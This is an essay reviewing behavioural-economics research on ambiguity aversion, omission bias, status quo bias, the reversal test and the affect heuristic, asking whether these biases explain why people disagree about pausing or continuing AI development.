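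Individual students varied a great deal. As the evidence got thinner, aversion rose for 73 of them and fell for 23. Forty students liked ambiguity when it was slight but disliked it past some threshold. On average, that threshold lay between a sample of two red and seven black balls, which they were happy to bet on, and a sample of two red and six black.

This suggests another way the two sides could come to disagree. If you regard the hundred harmless inventions from Alexander's discussion of base rates as draws from the same urn as AI, you have a fairly large sample, and the remaining ambiguity might be low enough to like. If you think AI is a new kind of thing, you have no sample. Two people with the same threshold could therefore feel quite differently about the same technology.

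Klingebiel and Zhu study only probabilities that a person doesn't know but could in principle find out. They leave aside "ignorance", where the probabilities are unknowable. An urn holds a definite number of red balls, but it is less clear that AI catastrophe has a true probability that someone could discover. If it doesn't, even careful urn experiments may be a poor guide to how people react to AI.

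### Do experts grow out of it?

If ambiguity aversion is a failure to do the arithmetic, people who work with probabilities should show less of it. In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti compared 84 actuaries at an international congress in Berlin with 125 students at Bocconi University in Italy. Actuaries calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, and those in the study averaged 13 years of relevant experience. Both groups bet on the color of a card from a deck. The prize was €20 for students and €200 for actuaries, though only one actuary in ten was paid.

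Both groups valued a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards about 19% less than one that was half red and half black. An actuary who valued the known deck at €100 would value the unknown one at around €81.

Students and actuaries differed when the odds were known but had to be calculated. In one version, the deck was equally likely to have 25% or 75% red cards, so the overall chance of red was still 50%. Students marked this bet down by about 14%, and actuaries by only about 2%. So the actuaries could do the arithmetic and had little objection to complicated odds, but they still disliked unknown ones.

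This makes it hard to dismiss ambiguity aversion as a beginner's mistake, and it means that AI experts could have it as well as the public. In a sample of Americans, Jabarian and Lazarus found a correlation of 0.95 between avoiding an ambiguous bet and avoiding a complicated bet with known odds, but among the actuaries the two attitudes were almost unrelated. Some of the public's dislike of the uncertainty about AI may therefore be a dislike of how complicated the subject is.

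Attitudes to uncertain forecasts seem to be different again. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) showed people mock intelligence reports that gave a probability as either a single number or a range. Participants looking back at a forecast after the event tended to find the source more credible and less to blame if it had given a range. The researchers concluded that decision-makers aren't necessarily ambiguity averse about forecasts.

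This finding is consistent with the urn experiments, since a patient can respect a doctor for admitting that the odds of an operation are uncertain and still want a different operation. It suggests that experts who give a range for AI risk, or admit they don't know, won't necessarily lose their audience's respect.

### Is it about who knows more?

Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed in 1995 that people avoid unknown odds mainly when comparison with a bet they understand better, or with people who know more, makes them feel ignorant. On this view, called comparative ignorance, people find urn B unattractive because they compare it with urn A. Much of the aversion should disappear when people judge an unknown bet on its own.

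Chip Heath and Tversky found in 1991 that people often *like* betting on uncertain events in a field they think they know well. Engineers who build AI systems may feel competent to bet on them, while people who hear about AI only through arguments between experts may not. The comparison people make should matter too, so a referendum question that sets AI beside life as it is now should produce more aversion than a question about AI alone. Nobody has shown either effect for AI, and the first has exceptions, since some of the people most worried about AI are experts in it.

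*Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024) offers a version of this idea based on suspicion. In most urn experiments, the experimenter filled the urn or could have known what was in it. People have good reason to avoid deals in which the other party knows more than they do, such as a used car at a surprisingly low price. Participants may be applying this rule in the laboratory, where it doesn't belong.

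Chen therefore had participants create the uncertainty for one another. In Zurich, 418 people each picked one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to send to the others in their session. They then said how much they valued a bet on a coin toss and a bet on which symbol most of the others had sent. In 14 of the 16 sessions, bets on the symbols were more popular than bets on the coin. In a further experiment, winners received €4, and the unknown urn was again more popular. Removing the better-informed party had apparently reversed Ellsberg's result.

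The reversal has another possible explanation, which Chen partly accepts. Participants tended to bet on the symbol they themselves had sent. If you prefer the heart and think other people are like you, you may believe that hearts have a better than even chance. A mildly ambiguity-averse person would still take a bet that seems to have better odds.

Other attempts to remove the better-informed party have had mixed results, according to Chen's review. In one experiment, volunteers hammered nails into a box without knowing why, and balls bouncing down through the nails determined what the urn contained. Most participants still avoided the urn. In another, fellow participants filled the urn, and the aversion disappeared. One team found no aversion in decisions about a charity in rural India or treatment for severe diseases.

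If Chen is even partly right, people's reactions to AI should depend on whether they think nobody knows the odds or only that they themselves don't. AI companies know more about their systems than the public does, and they profit if the public accepts AI. Someone who suspects the companies of withholding what they know has a good reason to refuse AI, with no bias involved. That reason doesn't apply to someone who believes, like Cowen, that the future of AI is equally unknown to everyone. On Chen's account, only the belief that companies are withholding something should make people wary. A survey could easily ask people which of the two they believe, and a difference between the groups would be more interesting than most results from urn experiments.

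### Choices that the rule can't explain

The α-maxmin rule assumes that people avoid unknown odds because the odds might be bad. Two experiments suggest that this isn't the whole story.

Jabarian and Lazarus offered 708 Americans a bet on two balls. You draw a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, put it back and draw again. You win $3 if the colors match. The unknown mix can only help you, because the chance of a match is 50% if the mix is even and higher if it isn't. If the share of red balls is *p*, the chance is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². With one-third red and two-thirds blue, it is 5/9, or about 56%.

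The chance of winning this bet is 50% at worst and 100% at best, so anyone who follows the α-maxmin rule should like it at least as much as an ordinary 50% chance. Even someone with α = 1, who considers only the worst case, would be indifferent. But 55% of participants valued a single draw from an urn with a known even mix more highly. On average, they valued the known bet at $1.18 and the unknown one at $1.01.

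To check whether participants understood that a lopsided urn is better for them, the researchers also offered some of them bets on urns with limits on the mix. These participants valued the two-ball bet at $0.99 when the urn had between 40 and 60 red balls out of 100, and at $2.08 when it had between 95 and 100. They seemed to understand well enough, but they still preferred the known urn as strongly as everyone else did. The researchers couldn't rule out that some people thought the contents of the urn might change between draws.

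Kuzmics and colleagues used a design closer to Ellsberg's. Their unknown urn had green and yellow balls, and the known urn had 49 white balls out of 100. Before the bet, participants would see two balls drawn from the unknown urn and returned to it. They had to say in advance what they would bet on after each possible sequence. Many chose white if the two balls had different colors, since drawing one green and one yellow ball seems to give no information about the mix.

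A better plan is to bet on green after green-then-yellow, and on yellow after yellow-then-green. The two sequences are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so you are equally likely to end up betting on each color. Across all the mixed draws, that gives you exactly a 50% chance of winning, which is better than 49% and leaves no ambiguity. Still, 18 of the 27 participants chose plans that this kind of reasoning rules out. The experiment was very small, and its puzzle is harder than Ellsberg's. But the share is about the same as in the classic experiments, and most of these participants said they would also have bet on white without seeing any balls.

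In both experiments, people turned down an unknown option whose worst case was at least as good as the known one. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity in itself, not just the bad outcomes it might conceal. The α in the worked example is then a convenient way to describe some choices, but a poor account of how people think. A person who feels this way about AI may still favor delay even if you convince them that delay has the worse worst case. To change their mind, they would have to see and feel that delay is uncertain.

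### The replication

*Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance* (Curley, Yates and Abrams, 1986) tested several reasons why people might avoid ambiguity: they expect an urn with unknown contents to be stacked against them, they expect to regret a bad choice, they worry about what others will think of it, they use ambiguity only to break ties, or they dislike uncertainty of any sort. The worry about other people's judgment was the most promising explanation, according to PCI RR's *Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance* (2022). PCI RR, which reviews registered reports, accepted a plan by Sze Ying Yiu and Gilad Feldman to repeat the 1986 study.

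In a master's thesis, *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*, Yiu (2022) replicated the basic effect with 804 Americans, who again tended to avoid the ambiguous option. The effect was modest, at 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect association), with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.27. People who disliked risk also tended to dislike ambiguity, with a correlation of 0.38. Kocher and colleagues had found no significant correlation, so it remains unclear whether the two attitudes are related.

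The thesis supports three of the reasons: the expectation that the urn is stacked against you, the fear of regret, and the worry about what others will think. The last two had effect sizes of about *d* = 1.4, which is unusually large for this field, and some participants may have guessed the purpose of the questions. Still, the expectation of a stacked urn fits Chen's suspicion about better-informed opponents, which the 1986 study did not support.

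Fear of being judged could matter especially for AI policy, because officials and executives make these decisions in public. Most people would blame an official who approved a system that then caused a disaster, but it is less certain that they would blame one whose caution delayed a cure. If they wouldn't, an official who fears blame will lean toward delay even without a view about the odds.

### Nobody has measured it for AI

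Ambiguity aversion is real, at least for moderate chances of winning money. But no study seems to have measured people's attitudes to ambiguity about how advanced AI will turn out, let alone compared the risk-concerned with the risk-skeptical. A few come close. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* describes a survey by Beatrice Magistro and Sophie Borwein that asked about 3,000 Canadians and Americans about AI and about uncertainty in general. But the article's example question offers a choice between $1,000 for sure and a coin toss for $2,000. A coin toss has known odds, so the question measures attitudes to risk, and an ambiguity-averse person might not mind the toss.

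Other work looks at people as users of AI. Schmidt and Biessmann's *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration* is about how risk, ambiguity and transparency affect people who work with AI predictions. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) is about privacy harms and economic risk when people adopt personalized AI. Someone may rely on a chatbot with unknown error rates and still object to building a superintelligence, or the other way round.

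Klingebiel and Zhu's method would adapt well to AI. Researchers can't pay out on a bet about human extinction, but they can on nearer events, such as whether a major AI accident will happen by a certain date. They could ask each participant what known chance of winning is as good as a bet that the accident happens, and what known chance is as good as a bet that it doesn't. The amount by which the two chances add up to less than 100% would measure the person's ambiguity aversion about AI, separately from how likely they think an accident is.

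The same participants should then answer matching questions about the consequences of a pause, such as whether a rival country would take the lead. If risk-concerned participants showed more aversion on the AI questions and risk-skeptical participants showed more on the pause questions, ambiguity aversion would be a plausible explanation for their disagreement. If the two groups' answers were similar on both sets of questions, it would be a poor explanation, even if the effect replicates well in urn experiments.

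## Omission bias and status quo bias: which choice counts as doing nothing

When people imagine everyone doing nothing about AI, some picture the world staying as it is, without superintelligence. Others picture the labs carrying on as they have for years, building more and more capable systems until somebody stops them. The difference matters because two biases favor whatever a person thinks of as doing nothing. People with omission bias judge harm from an action as worse than equal harm from inaction. People with status quo bias favor an option because it is the current or previously chosen one.

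Unlike ambiguity aversion, these two biases could explain wanting to go ahead as easily as wanting to wait, depending on which choice seems like doing nothing.

### Vaccines and missing information

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published the best-known experiment on omission bias in 1990. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) recounts its design. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine that they would accept. A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept anything below 10 in 10,000. Most participants answered well below 9, and the average answer in this group was about 5. Some wouldn't accept any risk from the vaccine.

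For the average reluctant participant, then, one death from the vaccine counted about as much as two from the flu. Participants were much less reluctant when told that the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of the flu. Baron and Ritov also cite a study of real decisions, which found that mothers who showed the bias tended to be more resistant to the DPT vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.

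The 1990 study (reprinted as *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, 2000) also tested the effect of missing information. In one version, some children belonged to a "risk group" for death from the vaccine, but no available test could identify them. The overall chance of death was the same as before, so this information was useless. People still became even more reluctant to vaccinate, and not because they assumed their own child was in the group. Mentioning a risk group for death from the flu made no difference.

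So people counted missing information against the vaccine, but they didn't count similar gaps against leaving the child unvaccinated. Of the findings on omission bias, this one comes closest to the split over AI, because the participants treated missing information as a reason not to act. Someone who sees building AI as the act may count every open question about AI against building it and never ask what is unknown about a world that holds back. Someone who sees a ban as the act may do the opposite. This is a guess about how a result from hypothetical vaccines would carry over to AI, but researchers could test it.

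### The tennis player who said nothing

Vaccination is a complicated subject for people who already have opinions about it. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) used simpler stories. In one, John, a club player, is about to play the tennis star Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In some endings John recommends the dressing, while in another Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing. Lendl gets a stomachache either way.

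Of 57 students who compared the endings, 37 rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. In a story about a witness who either lies to the police or tells them nothing, 39 of 57 rated saying nothing as less immoral. Most of the students who showed the bias, including one who wrote that John "doesn't plant the seed" but just lets it grow, said that he did less to cause the stomachache when he was silent.

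People have good reason to judge actions more harshly than omissions in everyday life, because someone who acts usually means to, while someone who fails to act may not have noticed anything. Spranca and colleagues therefore ran a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it unprompted. Of the 33 students who agreed that John's intentions were the same in both endings, 10 still thought the recommendation was worse. That is a much smaller share than in the original version, but the researchers had also changed a few other things, such as leaving out what happened to Lendl.

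In a further experiment, 48 participants rated treatment and inaction on a scale from −100 to 100. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that prevented this had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In other cases the two figures were reversed. Once the risks were balanced out, participants rated inaction 16 points higher than treatment on average. The gap was 11 points when they imagined being a doctor and 23 when they imagined being a public health official, though this difference could have been due to chance. But when treatment was the safer option, they rated inaction above it in only 13% of comparisons, so given clear numbers, most people chose the lower risk even if it meant acting. Nobody has numbers like these for AI, which may leave more room for the bias.

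### The effect replicates, more weakly for decisions

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans in a preregistered study. The original students had seen all the endings side by side, which might have encouraged them to look for a difference. This time each person read only one ending of each story. These are the effect sizes, with positive numbers where people gave higher ratings to action:

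| Judgment | Tennis story (*d*) | Witness story (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| How immoral the behavior was | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| How much compensation the victim deserved | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Whether the person understood what would follow | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Whether the person meant it to happen | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Whether the person regretted it | −0.18 | −0.26 |

FORRT's replication database lists the original result as successfully replicated in its entry *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*.

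The last two rows show that participants expected slightly *more* regret after inaction and thought that the person who acted had meant more harm. The first result doesn't fit psychologists' common explanation of omission bias, which is that people feel more regret about harm they caused by acting. Participants may have imagined that a schemer like John would regret not having done more to win. Because of the second result, some of the 0.45 may not be bias, since it is reasonable to infer a weaker intention from silence.

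Feldman's group later pooled the results of 21 samples from 13 articles in a preregistered meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022). The average effect was 0.45, on a scale nearly the same as *d*, with a wide margin of error from 0.14 to 0.77. An early version of the analysis, Yeung, Yay and Feldman's poster *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, had put the effect at 0.80. Some tests pointed to publication bias, but the effect survived most of the corrections.

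The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Whether to build advanced AI is a decision, so the weaker effect applies, although a politician who expects voters to assign blame may care about the stronger one.

### Do people prefer inaction, or something else?

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubted that the earlier vaccine studies showed a bias toward inaction. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks from the disease and the vaccine were balanced, and a clear majority in both groups said yes. They attributed the earlier results partly to how researchers had asked the question. Participants had to name the highest death rate they would accept, a strange task that can make people look more opposed to vaccines than they are.

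In their study, the regret people expected to feel if things went badly predicted whether they intended to vaccinate. For some this was a reason to vaccinate, and for others it was a reason not to. Few mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choice. If the same is true of AI, people who dread having helped cause a disaster will want to stop development, and people who dread having blocked a cure for cancer will want to continue it, whether or not they have a view about which option counts as doing nothing.

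Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data in which the bias persisted. They conceded that people differ considerably and that some have the opposite tendency, an action bias, but argued that omission bias would still be a concern if only a substantial minority had it. The best reading of the evidence is probably that omission bias is common but far from universal, and that a policy debate can include many people who lean the other way.

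That suggests a simple explanation for the split over AI. Perhaps the risk-concerned have omission bias and the risk-skeptical have action bias, and both see building as the act. Technology companies might attract people who would rather do something than nothing, and working there may encourage that preference. In one case tested in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995), people judged whether a manager should change a production process. When the manager didn't know how the change would turn out, people thought it was better to make it. A person who thinks of AI as one more improvement to a production process might feel the same way about it.

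In their 2004 reply, Baron and Ritov also concluded that the bias has more to do with whether a harm is caused directly or indirectly than with action and inaction as such. This is a problem for any explanation based on what counts as doing nothing. If an AI system kills people, a machine that somebody built has directly caused their deaths. If a ban delays a cure, the patients die of their disease, and the ban is only an indirect cause. Deaths from AI would therefore seem more direct than deaths from a ban, whichever choice a person sees as doing nothing. On this account, omission bias pushes nearly everyone toward holding back, so it doesn't explain why some people want to go ahead.

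Another rival explanation is that people prefer what is normal. Prentice and Koehler studied this preference in judgments of blame in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*. Baron and Ritov found it too, but it was small and couldn't account for omission bias. This preference would probably favor the builders, at least in countries where people are used to companies releasing new technology without asking permission.

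### The same choice with a different starting point

Pennsylvania and New Jersey once gave drivers a similar choice about car insurance, but with different defaults. Pennsylvania drivers started with a full right to sue after an accident and could give up part of it for a lower premium. New Jersey drivers started with a limited right and could pay more for the full one. In a survey of such choices, 75% of Pennsylvanians kept the full right, while only 20% of people in New Jersey bought it. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) cites this as one of several real-world cases. The two groups might have differed in other ways, but such differences seem unlikely to explain a 55-point gap.

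The majorities in the states made opposite choices on much the same question because the states had set different starting points. An explanation of the split over AI needs to show how this kind of opposite result can arise.

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named status quo bias in 1988 and tested it in experiments that varied which option, if any, was the current arrangement. In one question, a highway safety commission has to divide its money between safer cars and safer roads. Some participants chose among four ways of dividing it. Others were told that the commission already used one of the four and could keep it or change it. For 17 of the 24 options in the four-option questions, people, as expected, chose the option most often when it was the current arrangement, less often when no option was, and least often when a different option was.

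Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the questions in two preregistered studies, with 311 and 316 Americans. Answers to the questions about the safety budget, investments and college jobs again showed a status quo bias, which was strongest for the budget question. On that question, the odds of someone choosing an option were at least 2.5 times as high when it was the current arrangement as when it was one of the alternatives. The question about the color of a new car gave little or no evidence of the bias.

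The failure may be the most informative of the four results. When you change the color of a car you have ordered, you know exactly what you will get. Changing jobs means moving house and making new friends, without knowing whether you will like the work. The researchers in 1988 had tried to rule out such difficulties in their descriptions, but Xiao and colleagues suspect that participants may have assumed them anyway. If so, some apparent status quo bias is ordinary caution about difficulties that the question left out. It also means that people won't show much status quo bias over trivial changes, but changes to AI policy are not trivial.

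Research on defaults is closely related, because a default is what people get unless they choose something else, as when an employer enrolls everyone in a pension plan and lets them opt out. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults and found a fairly large average effect, *d* = 0.68. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues reported an average of 0.43 across a much broader set of "nudges", or small changes in how choices are presented, with the largest effect in the category that includes defaults. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied that publication bias had inflated the figures. After correcting for it, they estimated an average of 0.04 for all nudges, although their result for the category that includes defaults was less clear.

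The typical size of default effects is therefore uncertain. These effects may also have little to do with opinions about AI, because many people stay in a pension plan only to avoid the paperwork, and forming an opinion requires none.

### Holding on to unknown odds

In most experiments on ambiguity, people choose between two bets that they don't own. In *Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias* (2006), Mercè Roca, Robin Hogarth and John Maule gave some participants one of the bets first. Their first experiment presented 180 British students with Ellsberg's two urns, one with an unknown mix of colors and one split half and half, and a hypothetical prize of £10. One group chose an urn. The second group received a ticket for the urn with the unknown mix and could keep it or swap it for a ticket for the other urn. The third group also received the ticket, but picked a color before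 hearing about the swap.

The test statistics imply that about 39% of the first group chose the unknown urn, the usual sign of ambiguity aversion. About 59% of the second group and 75% of the third kept it, so holding a ticket was enough to reverse Ellsberg's result. Roca and colleagues suggest that students who had already picked a color feared they would regret swapping if that color came up. The status quo bias also appeared in later experiments with real money and a stock-market setting.

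People may keep an option with unknown odds if they think of it as already theirs, as the students did with their tickets. This could explain why someone who sees rapid AI progress as the course we are already on would admit that the odds are unknown and still want to go ahead.

Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, tested all four combinations of known and unknown odds with 143 students at New York University. The students first made 15 choices between one particular gamble and a series of others. The experimenters then gave them that gamble and presented the same choices again as offers to swap it. The unknown mix in the bag of chips depended on the last two digits of the Dow Jones index at the end of the session, so the students could see that the experimenters hadn't rigged it.

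| Gamble the student owned | Gambles on offer | Increase in choosing the owned gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | Unknown odds | 12 points |
| Unknown odds | Known odds | 10 points |
| Known odds | Known odds | 4 points (not significant) |
| Unknown odds | Unknown odds | 1 point (not significant) |

The bias appeared only when the two options were of different kinds. Maltz and Romagnoli think such options are harder to compare, and that people who can't compare them keep what they have. Standard theories don't predict this pattern. If people dislike losses more than they like gains, for instance, they should keep what they own in all four cases.

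Someone who sees ordinary life as the known option and superintelligence as the unknown one is in the first row, so we would expect them to be somewhat attached to ordinary life. Cowen is harder to place because he calls AI progress a plunge we have already taken, but also thinks upheaval is coming whatever we decide. Both of his options therefore have unknown odds, which puts him in the last row. That row shows no sign of status quo bias, so his conclusion would need another explanation.

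The effects are also modest. Students wanted about 5% or 6% more in expected winnings to give up a gamble they owned. A preference of that size could decide a close choice, but it wouldn't change the mind of someone who thinks one option is much more dangerous.

### AI has more than one way of doing nothing

Cowen's essay advises taking the plunge, then adds that "We already have taken the plunge." If so, continuing development counts as doing nothing, and regulating it counts as acting. Anyone who calls for a halt is then proposing to interfere with something already under way, and would share responsibility for whatever the halt led to. The Statement on Superintelligence instead treats developing superintelligence as something nobody has begun and people should not begin without good reason.

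Many people think of the status quo in both ways. The title of Team Human's petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, presents human control as something we have now and might lose. But the petition also calls on governments to slow AI development, which implies that development is already under way.

There is no superintelligence today, but companies are trying to build it, so a person can take either its absence or the effort to build it as the status quo. This ambiguity rarely comes up in laboratory studies, where the status quo is something like a highway budget, which stays the same until somebody changes it.

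Baron and Ritov note that experiments tend to mix omission bias with status quo bias, because keeping the status quo usually requires no action. In 1992 they separated the two by telling participants that they would have to act to keep the status quo and could lose it by doing nothing. Participants then favored giving it up. Baron and Ritov's 1994 paper also reports some attachment to the status quo for its own sake, so the two biases can favor different choices.

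They do so for AI, because continued progress is a status quo that takes an enormous amount of work. Companies have to hire researchers, build data centers and run the training. What counts as inaction depends on who is deciding:

| Decision | If the decision-maker does nothing | If the current course continues |
|---|---|---|
| A lab decides whether to train a more capable model | No new model | A new model |
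| A legislature decides whether to ban such models | New models | New models |
| A regulator decides whether to license one, where the law requires a license | No new model | No new model without a license |

A pause is therefore an omission for a lab and an act for a legislature. If omission bias were strong, you would expect people who imagine themselves in the lab to be more cautious about AI than those who imagine themselves in the legislature, even if they agreed about the risk. The last row shows how a law could change the starting point, as the insurance laws did in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Once the law requires a license, a company has to argue for each new model, and the model stays blocked if officials do nothing.

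### How far the biases could move a verdict

Suppose that a person counts harm from an act double, as the reluctant participants in the vaccine study did on average. Suppose also that they expect a halt to AI development to cause 10 units of harm, mostly through diseases that AI would have cured. Their verdict then depends on how much harm they expect from building, and on which option they see as the act:

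| Expected harm from building | No bias | Building is the act | Halting is the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Build | Build | Build |
| 8 | Build | Halt | Build |
| 15 | Halt | Halt | Build |
| 25 | Halt | Halt | Halt |

Two people who agree about the harms reach opposite verdicts only in the middle rows, where the harm from building is between half and twice the harm from halting. In the other rows they reach the same verdict, even if they disagree about which choice counts as doing nothing.

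If someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, building it would cause 80 million deaths in expectation. Which choice they see as doing nothing would matter only if they thought a halt would lose between 40 and 160 million lives that AI could have saved. Around 60 million people die every year, so someone with high hopes for AI medicine could easily have an estimate in that range. An estimate of a few hundred thousand lives would fall far below it.

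A person who says that nobody knows can't estimate the ratio of the two harms. If they therefore treat the harms as about equal, they fall in the middle of the range, where their conclusion depends entirely on which choice they see as doing nothing. So the bias might most affect people who plead ignorance and then draw a conclusion. It should affect someone like Stuart Russell much less, because he argues from an estimate of the risk.

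### What sets the starting point?

These biases don't explain why one person takes the present state of AI as the status quo while another takes the present direction of its development. They only exaggerate that difference. In the experiments, researchers set the starting point by handing out a ticket or describing a budget, and in the insurance case a state legislature set it. Nobody has set one for AI, so something else must determine which starting point people use.

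Familiarity with AI may partly explain why people disagree about what counts as the status quo. An engineer who has watched models improve every few months may see improvement as normal, while a person who first heard of chatbots in 2022 may see a sudden break with the past. But familiarity can't fully explain the disagreement, because many engineers who have watched the whole process are among the most worried.

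The opinion could also come first. A person who already wants AI development to stop has a reason to describe it as a reckless act, and a person who wants it to continue has a reason to describe it as the natural course of events. In that case, the opinion determines which choice the person counts as doing nothing, and neither bias explains where the opinion came from.

A survey experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could tell half the participants that companies are developing more and more capable AI, and ask whether governments should stop them. They could tell the other half that nobody has yet built AI that outperforms humans at everything, and ask whether governments should let companies build it. Both descriptions are true. If support for going ahead were much higher in the first group, the starting point would be influencing people's answers. If support were about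 the same in both groups, the starting point would look more like a label people attach to a view they already hold.

Before participants hear either description, researchers could ask them what they expect to happen if no government acts, and how likely they think a catastrophe is. If what they expected without government action predicted their opinion on regulation, even among people who gave the same odds of catastrophe, that would be better evidence for these biases than anything in the current literature.

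### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to catch status quo bias in your own thinking. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, developed it for an argument about whether to make people more intelligent, a change whose long-term effects are hard to predict. It works like this:

1. Take something that could be higher or lower, such as average intelligence, and a proposal to raise it that you think is bad.
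2. Ask whether lowering it would also be bad.
3. If you think so, you believe that the present level is about the best one available. Explain why.
4. If you can't, suspect that you prefer the present level because it is the present one.

A quantity can take many values and only a few of them are likely to be best, so it would be surprising if the current value were one of them. *Reversal test*, a page on the forum LessWrong, uses lifespan as an example. People who think much longer human lives would be bad should either want shorter lives or have a strong reason to think our present lifespan is ideal.

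The same test can be applied to the pace of AI development. Someone who opposes both slowing it down and speeding it up, for instance by having governments pay for twice as many data centers, thinks that today's pace is about right. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because nobody chose this pace. It depends on the supply of chips, investor sentiment and the rivalry between a few companies.

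Most people with firm views on AI pass this test easily, because enthusiasts who want AI sooner and worried people who want it later would both change the current pace. Moderates who oppose any change of speed need to explain why the current pace is better than a faster or slower one, and such moderates may be common in governments.

The test gives a different result if you apply it to how capable AI is instead of how fast it is improving. Someone who wants to freeze AI at today's level, but wouldn't trade the systems they already use for less capable ones, seems to think that the best level of AI is whatever the labs had reached when the question came up. The Statement on Superintelligence largely avoids this problem because its limit is superintelligence and, on Zvi Mowshowitz's reading, it doesn't restrict ordinary AI.

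People who favor a freeze can reply that we have lived with today's AI and know roughly what it does to us, whereas a much more capable system might do anything. This argument rests on evidence about the present level of capability rather than attachment to it, and whether it justifies putting the burden of proof on the builders depends on the strength of the reasons, not on bias. But the test again challenges different people depending on what one holds fixed: those who treat the present direction as the status quo when the test is about pace, and those who treat the present state that way when it is about capability.

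### When changing course costs too much

Even if a different pace would be better, the change might not be worth the effort and expense. To slow AI down, governments would have to negotiate a treaty, inspect data centers and deal with companies that move abroad. To speed it up, they would have to find the money, electricity and engineers. Someone could therefore oppose both changes without believing that the current pace is ideal.

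The strength of this objection depends on how long the benefits last. Suppose that switching to a better pace does 10 units of harm once, then brings 1 unit of benefit a year. The benefits make up for the harm after ten years. If superintelligence arrives in five years and the yearly benefits stop then, the switch does more harm than good, unless the slower pace also makes the arrival safer, which is the main reason people want a slowdown.

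Bostrom and Ord's test only shifts the burden of proof, and they accept that people can often meet it. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) thinks the test is too demanding. He argues that they overlooked a way to meet the burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they supposed.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test for people who defend the present by pointing to the risks and costs of change. In an AI version of the test, an earthquake shuts down every factory that makes AI chips. Governments quickly pay for new ones with the same capacity, so AI development continues at the same pace. A few years later the old factories reopen, and the pace is about to double. Should governments now close the new factories? Anyone who would leave them open accepts the doubled pace, and needs to explain why they opposed it before the earthquake.

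It also works in the other direction. Suppose a discovery is about to double the pace of AI development, and governments limit computing power to keep the pace steady. Later the gains from the discovery run out, and the pace will fall by half unless governments lift the limits. If you would keep the limits, you have a reason to favor slowing down today.

Each story includes both meanings of doing nothing. In the first step people act to keep the pace where it was, and in the last step they don't intervene. Someone who approves of both can't be defending the old pace for its own sake, but they might still have an ordinary reason for their final answer. For example, closing a working factory wastes money, and a person who would keep it open only for that reason hasn't learned anything from the story about how fast AI should go.

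## Feelings and easily recalled examples

Unlike omission bias and status quo bias, feelings and memories can sway someone's verdict on AI even when that person has no idea which choice counts as doing nothing. Someone who says nobody can know how AI will turn out may still like or dislike the thought of it, and may find a disaster much easier to picture than a century of ordinary progress, or the other way round.

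People who use the affect heuristic judge the risks and benefits of something by their overall good or bad feeling about it. Those who use the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Either habit could lead people to opposite conclusions about AI, since they differ in what they like and what they remember. It is much harder to show that the feelings and memories come before the conclusions.

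### One feeling, two judgments

In surveys, people usually see less benefit in the technologies they consider riskier, even though dangerous things are often useful. Most of the dangerous drugs in use do some good, for example, because few doctors would prescribe a drug that had severe side effects and cured nothing.

Melissa Finucane and colleagues proposed in 2000 that people judge both risk and benefit from a single feeling, so someone who likes nuclear power will think it both safe and useful, and someone who dislikes it will think it neither. In one experiment, the inverse relationship between people's ratings of risk and benefit was stronger when they had little time to think. In another, Finucane's team found that telling people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology changed their ratings of both.

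*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) reports two preregistered replications of the second experiment, with 776 Americans and 776 Britons. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a short text about each, and rated them again. For each participant, the texts made all three technologies look high in risk, low in risk, high in benefit or low in benefit. The low-benefit text about natural gas, for instance, explained that gas can't replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration, which has no bearing on how dangerous gas is.

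| What the text described | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk rises | −0.14 |

The first three results match the prediction. The last one doesn't, even though the text convinced participants that the technologies were less beneficial. The original data seem to show the same exception. Perhaps information about risk stirs up more feeling than information about benefits, or perhaps people know that useless things are often harmless.

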